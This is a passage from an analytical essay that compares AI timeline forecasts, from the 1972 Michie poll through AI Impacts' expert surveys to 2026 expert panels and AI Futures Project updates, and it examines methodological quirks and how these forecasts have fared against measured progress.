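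The biggest difference in the table is doubtful because AI Impacts used 2062 as the median for "others", although its own figure for late forecasters in that group is 2101. With that date, the median from Bainbridge's respondents would be 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later. Kruel's interviews are also in both sets of data, so that comparison is partly between the interviews and themselves. But the minPY rule often records a later year than the forecaster had in mind, while surveys usually ask for the median directly, which would make the measured gap too small. Surveys probably give later dates than statements, but the evidence for a gap of "a decade" is weak.

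Surveys of AI researchers can still be too optimistic, since people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this could shift forecasts by decades, although it couldn't separate this effect from the effect of real expertise. This bias matters less when comparing forecasts over time, as long as it stays about the same size.

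### The poll of 1972

The earliest known survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. It asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results as a chart in the journal *Nature*. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, and little else is known about the method. Sotala listed the 63 answers in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*:

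| Years until human-level AI | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The middle answer is the 32nd, which falls in the 50-year group, so AI Impacts gives the median as 50 years, or 2022. Muehlhauser instead reads that group as people who expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years. The poll had no option between 20 and 50, so a respondent who expected AI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) suggested that a number of people may have rounded up.

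On Muehlhauser's reading, the true median could be anywhere from just over 20 years to 50. If the expectations of the 20 people in that group were spread evenly across the range, the median would be about 42 years. Grace compared the 50-year figure with medians of 30 to 40 years in almost all later surveys and concluded that the 1972 respondents weren't noticeably more optimistic than modern ones. That conclusion also holds if the median was 42 years. But the poll can't show that timelines later shortened, because the apparent drop from 50 years to 35 could come entirely from the missing answer options.

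The poll is evidence against the claim that everyone in early AI expected success within a couple of decades. Only 17 of the 63 respondents chose 20 years or less. Even if everyone who chose 50 had meant less than 30, 37 people (59%) would have had horizons below 30 years, compared with all six of the pre-1980 statements in AI Impacts' data. Grace pointed out that if the few people with published forecasts disagreed with these 63, the published forecasters were the outliers.

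By 1972, though, researchers had waited sixteen years for AI since the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that launched the field, so their answers don't show what they would have said in 1957. They weren't reacting to the collapse in British funding, because the government based its cuts on James Lighthill's critical report, which had not yet been published when Michie's article appeared.

Michie's own article shows how someone could be excited about AI and still expect a long wait for human-level machines. He thought complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off. He wrote that it was a separate question how long it would then take to bring them near human ability.

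Sotala took the poll as some support for the view that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than people who volunteer predictions. AI Impacts objected that he had compared a survey from the 1970s with statements mostly from recent decades, so the difference might be due to when the predictions were made. Comparing the poll only with pre-1980 statements avoids this problem and also suggests that mainstream experts were more pessimistic, but there are only six such statements.

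When Grace wrote in January 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have proved right. Now that 2022 has passed, only the 26 people who said more than 50 years could still be right.

### From 2005 to the early 2010s

Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of experts until 2005, so surveys can't fill the MIRI dataset's gap in the 1970s and 1980s. The ones that followed were small and polled very different groups. In AI Impacts' list, the median horizon was 80 years for Bainbridge's 26 respondents in 2005, 31 years for the 21 at AGI-09, and 39 years for 35 participants at a 2011 conference on the impacts of AI.

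*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. The results first appeared in 2014, so the horizon was roughly 25 to 35 years. Horizons probably differ between these surveys more because of who answered than because of the year. A comparison of only two surveys could therefore show horizons lengthening or shortening, depending on which two were chosen.

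### AI Impacts' repeated survey

AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a much cleaner test. Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the questions have barely changed, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team writes to every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues, and keeps the invitation vague so that people don't take part because of the topic. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took the survey.

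Its main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which the survey defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random part of the sample gets a question about "full automation of labour" instead, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, the survey team fits a probability curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. These are the years in which the combined probability reaches 50%:

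| Survey | HLMI | Horizon | Full automation of labour | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The predicted date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022, so the horizon shrank about as fast as time passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. If researchers had always placed HLMI 45 years away, the date would have moved later, to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the 2023 survey to October, fourteen months after the previous one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between.

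Part of the second drop may come from a change in the sample. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two venues. AI Impacts expanded to six venues in 2023, and the new respondents may have predicted earlier dates. The added venues can't explain the earlier fall, from 45 to 38 years, because AI Impacts invited people from only two venues in both 2016 and 2022.

The horizon for the labour question lengthened by 22 years between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI horizon shortened. Both then fell sharply in 2023, so the evidence for a recent shortening is stronger than the evidence for a steady decline since 2016.

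The gap between the answers to the two questions is also hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both questions into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Its 50% date is well after 2047.

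Smaller differences in wording also affect the answers. Some respondents give the year by which HLMI has a certain probability of arriving, while others give its probability of arriving by a certain year. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues reported that in 2023 one version produced a horizon of 34 years and the other 17, so the closeness of the combined figure, 24 years, to the joke's 20 means little. The change since 2016 is more trustworthy because AI Impacts asked both versions each time, and a constant wording effect would largely cancel out.

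AI Impacts posted the report on the 2024 survey in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites one result from it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, less than two years into that expected wait of about 30 years, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). This was only one of the survey's milestones, and HLMI requires far more than mathematics, but it shows that the people who gave these long horizons could predict dates decades too late.

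### An expert panel and a bolder group in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of AI experts to forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

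The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it did happen by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, also gave 80% and had a median date of 2047.

The year 2050 is not the date by which the experts thought AGI more likely than not, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To reach an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach

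0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That gives a date of about 2057 and a horizon of 31 years. (This is approximate, since the 80% and the dates are separate medians and needn't describe any one expert.)

The conditional date is 24 years away, the same distance as HLMI in the 2023 survey. This match is poor evidence that three years passed without AGI coming any closer, because the panel consists of different people and its AGI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than a human. The 2023 figure also had no condition attached, so it is fairer to compare its 24 years with the panel's unconditional 31. Since the panel's definition looks easier to meet in most respects, its members were probably more cautious than the researchers of 2023. The comparison doesn't show whether either group had changed its mind.

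The panel did repeat one question about the overall impact of AI by 2040, using a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so changes in who answered can't explain the rise. But the rise is small, and the question was about impact rather than dates.

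The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It is narrower than human-level AI because it covers only AI research. The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that systems able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

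These forecasters have changed their dates several times. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, put an explosion in AI capabilities in 2027, but they later lengthened their forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described only a slight further shortening.

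The larger change in November happened mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

This group keeps moving its dates in response to measurements, so it is not simply repeating "20 years". But surveys are meant to balance sources like this one, because its members chose to publish, want a pause in frontier AI development, and warned that they had written the November update quickly and might have made modelling errors.

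### Forecasts against actual progress

Shorter-term forecasts give some indication of whether the cautious panel or the bolder group has been more accurate. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, scored forecasts against the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

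Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. He estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies were at $100 billion by July. Progress had been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but that scenario was still among the most accurate forecasts.

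Some forecasts were accurate or too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that respondents to one survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. Epoch AI found that forecasters had been too optimistic about the 2025 benchmarks, but didn't think they should change their views much as a result.

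Underestimating a benchmark also doesn't necessarily make someone's AGI date too late. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but it noted that someone could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think AGI is far away because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. The FrontierMath result would give such forecasters little reason to move a 2050 date earlier, but it would be a strong reason for those whose date depended on slow progress in mathematics or coding. The panel gave its dates in the spring, before the Navier–Stokes solution and METR's estimate.
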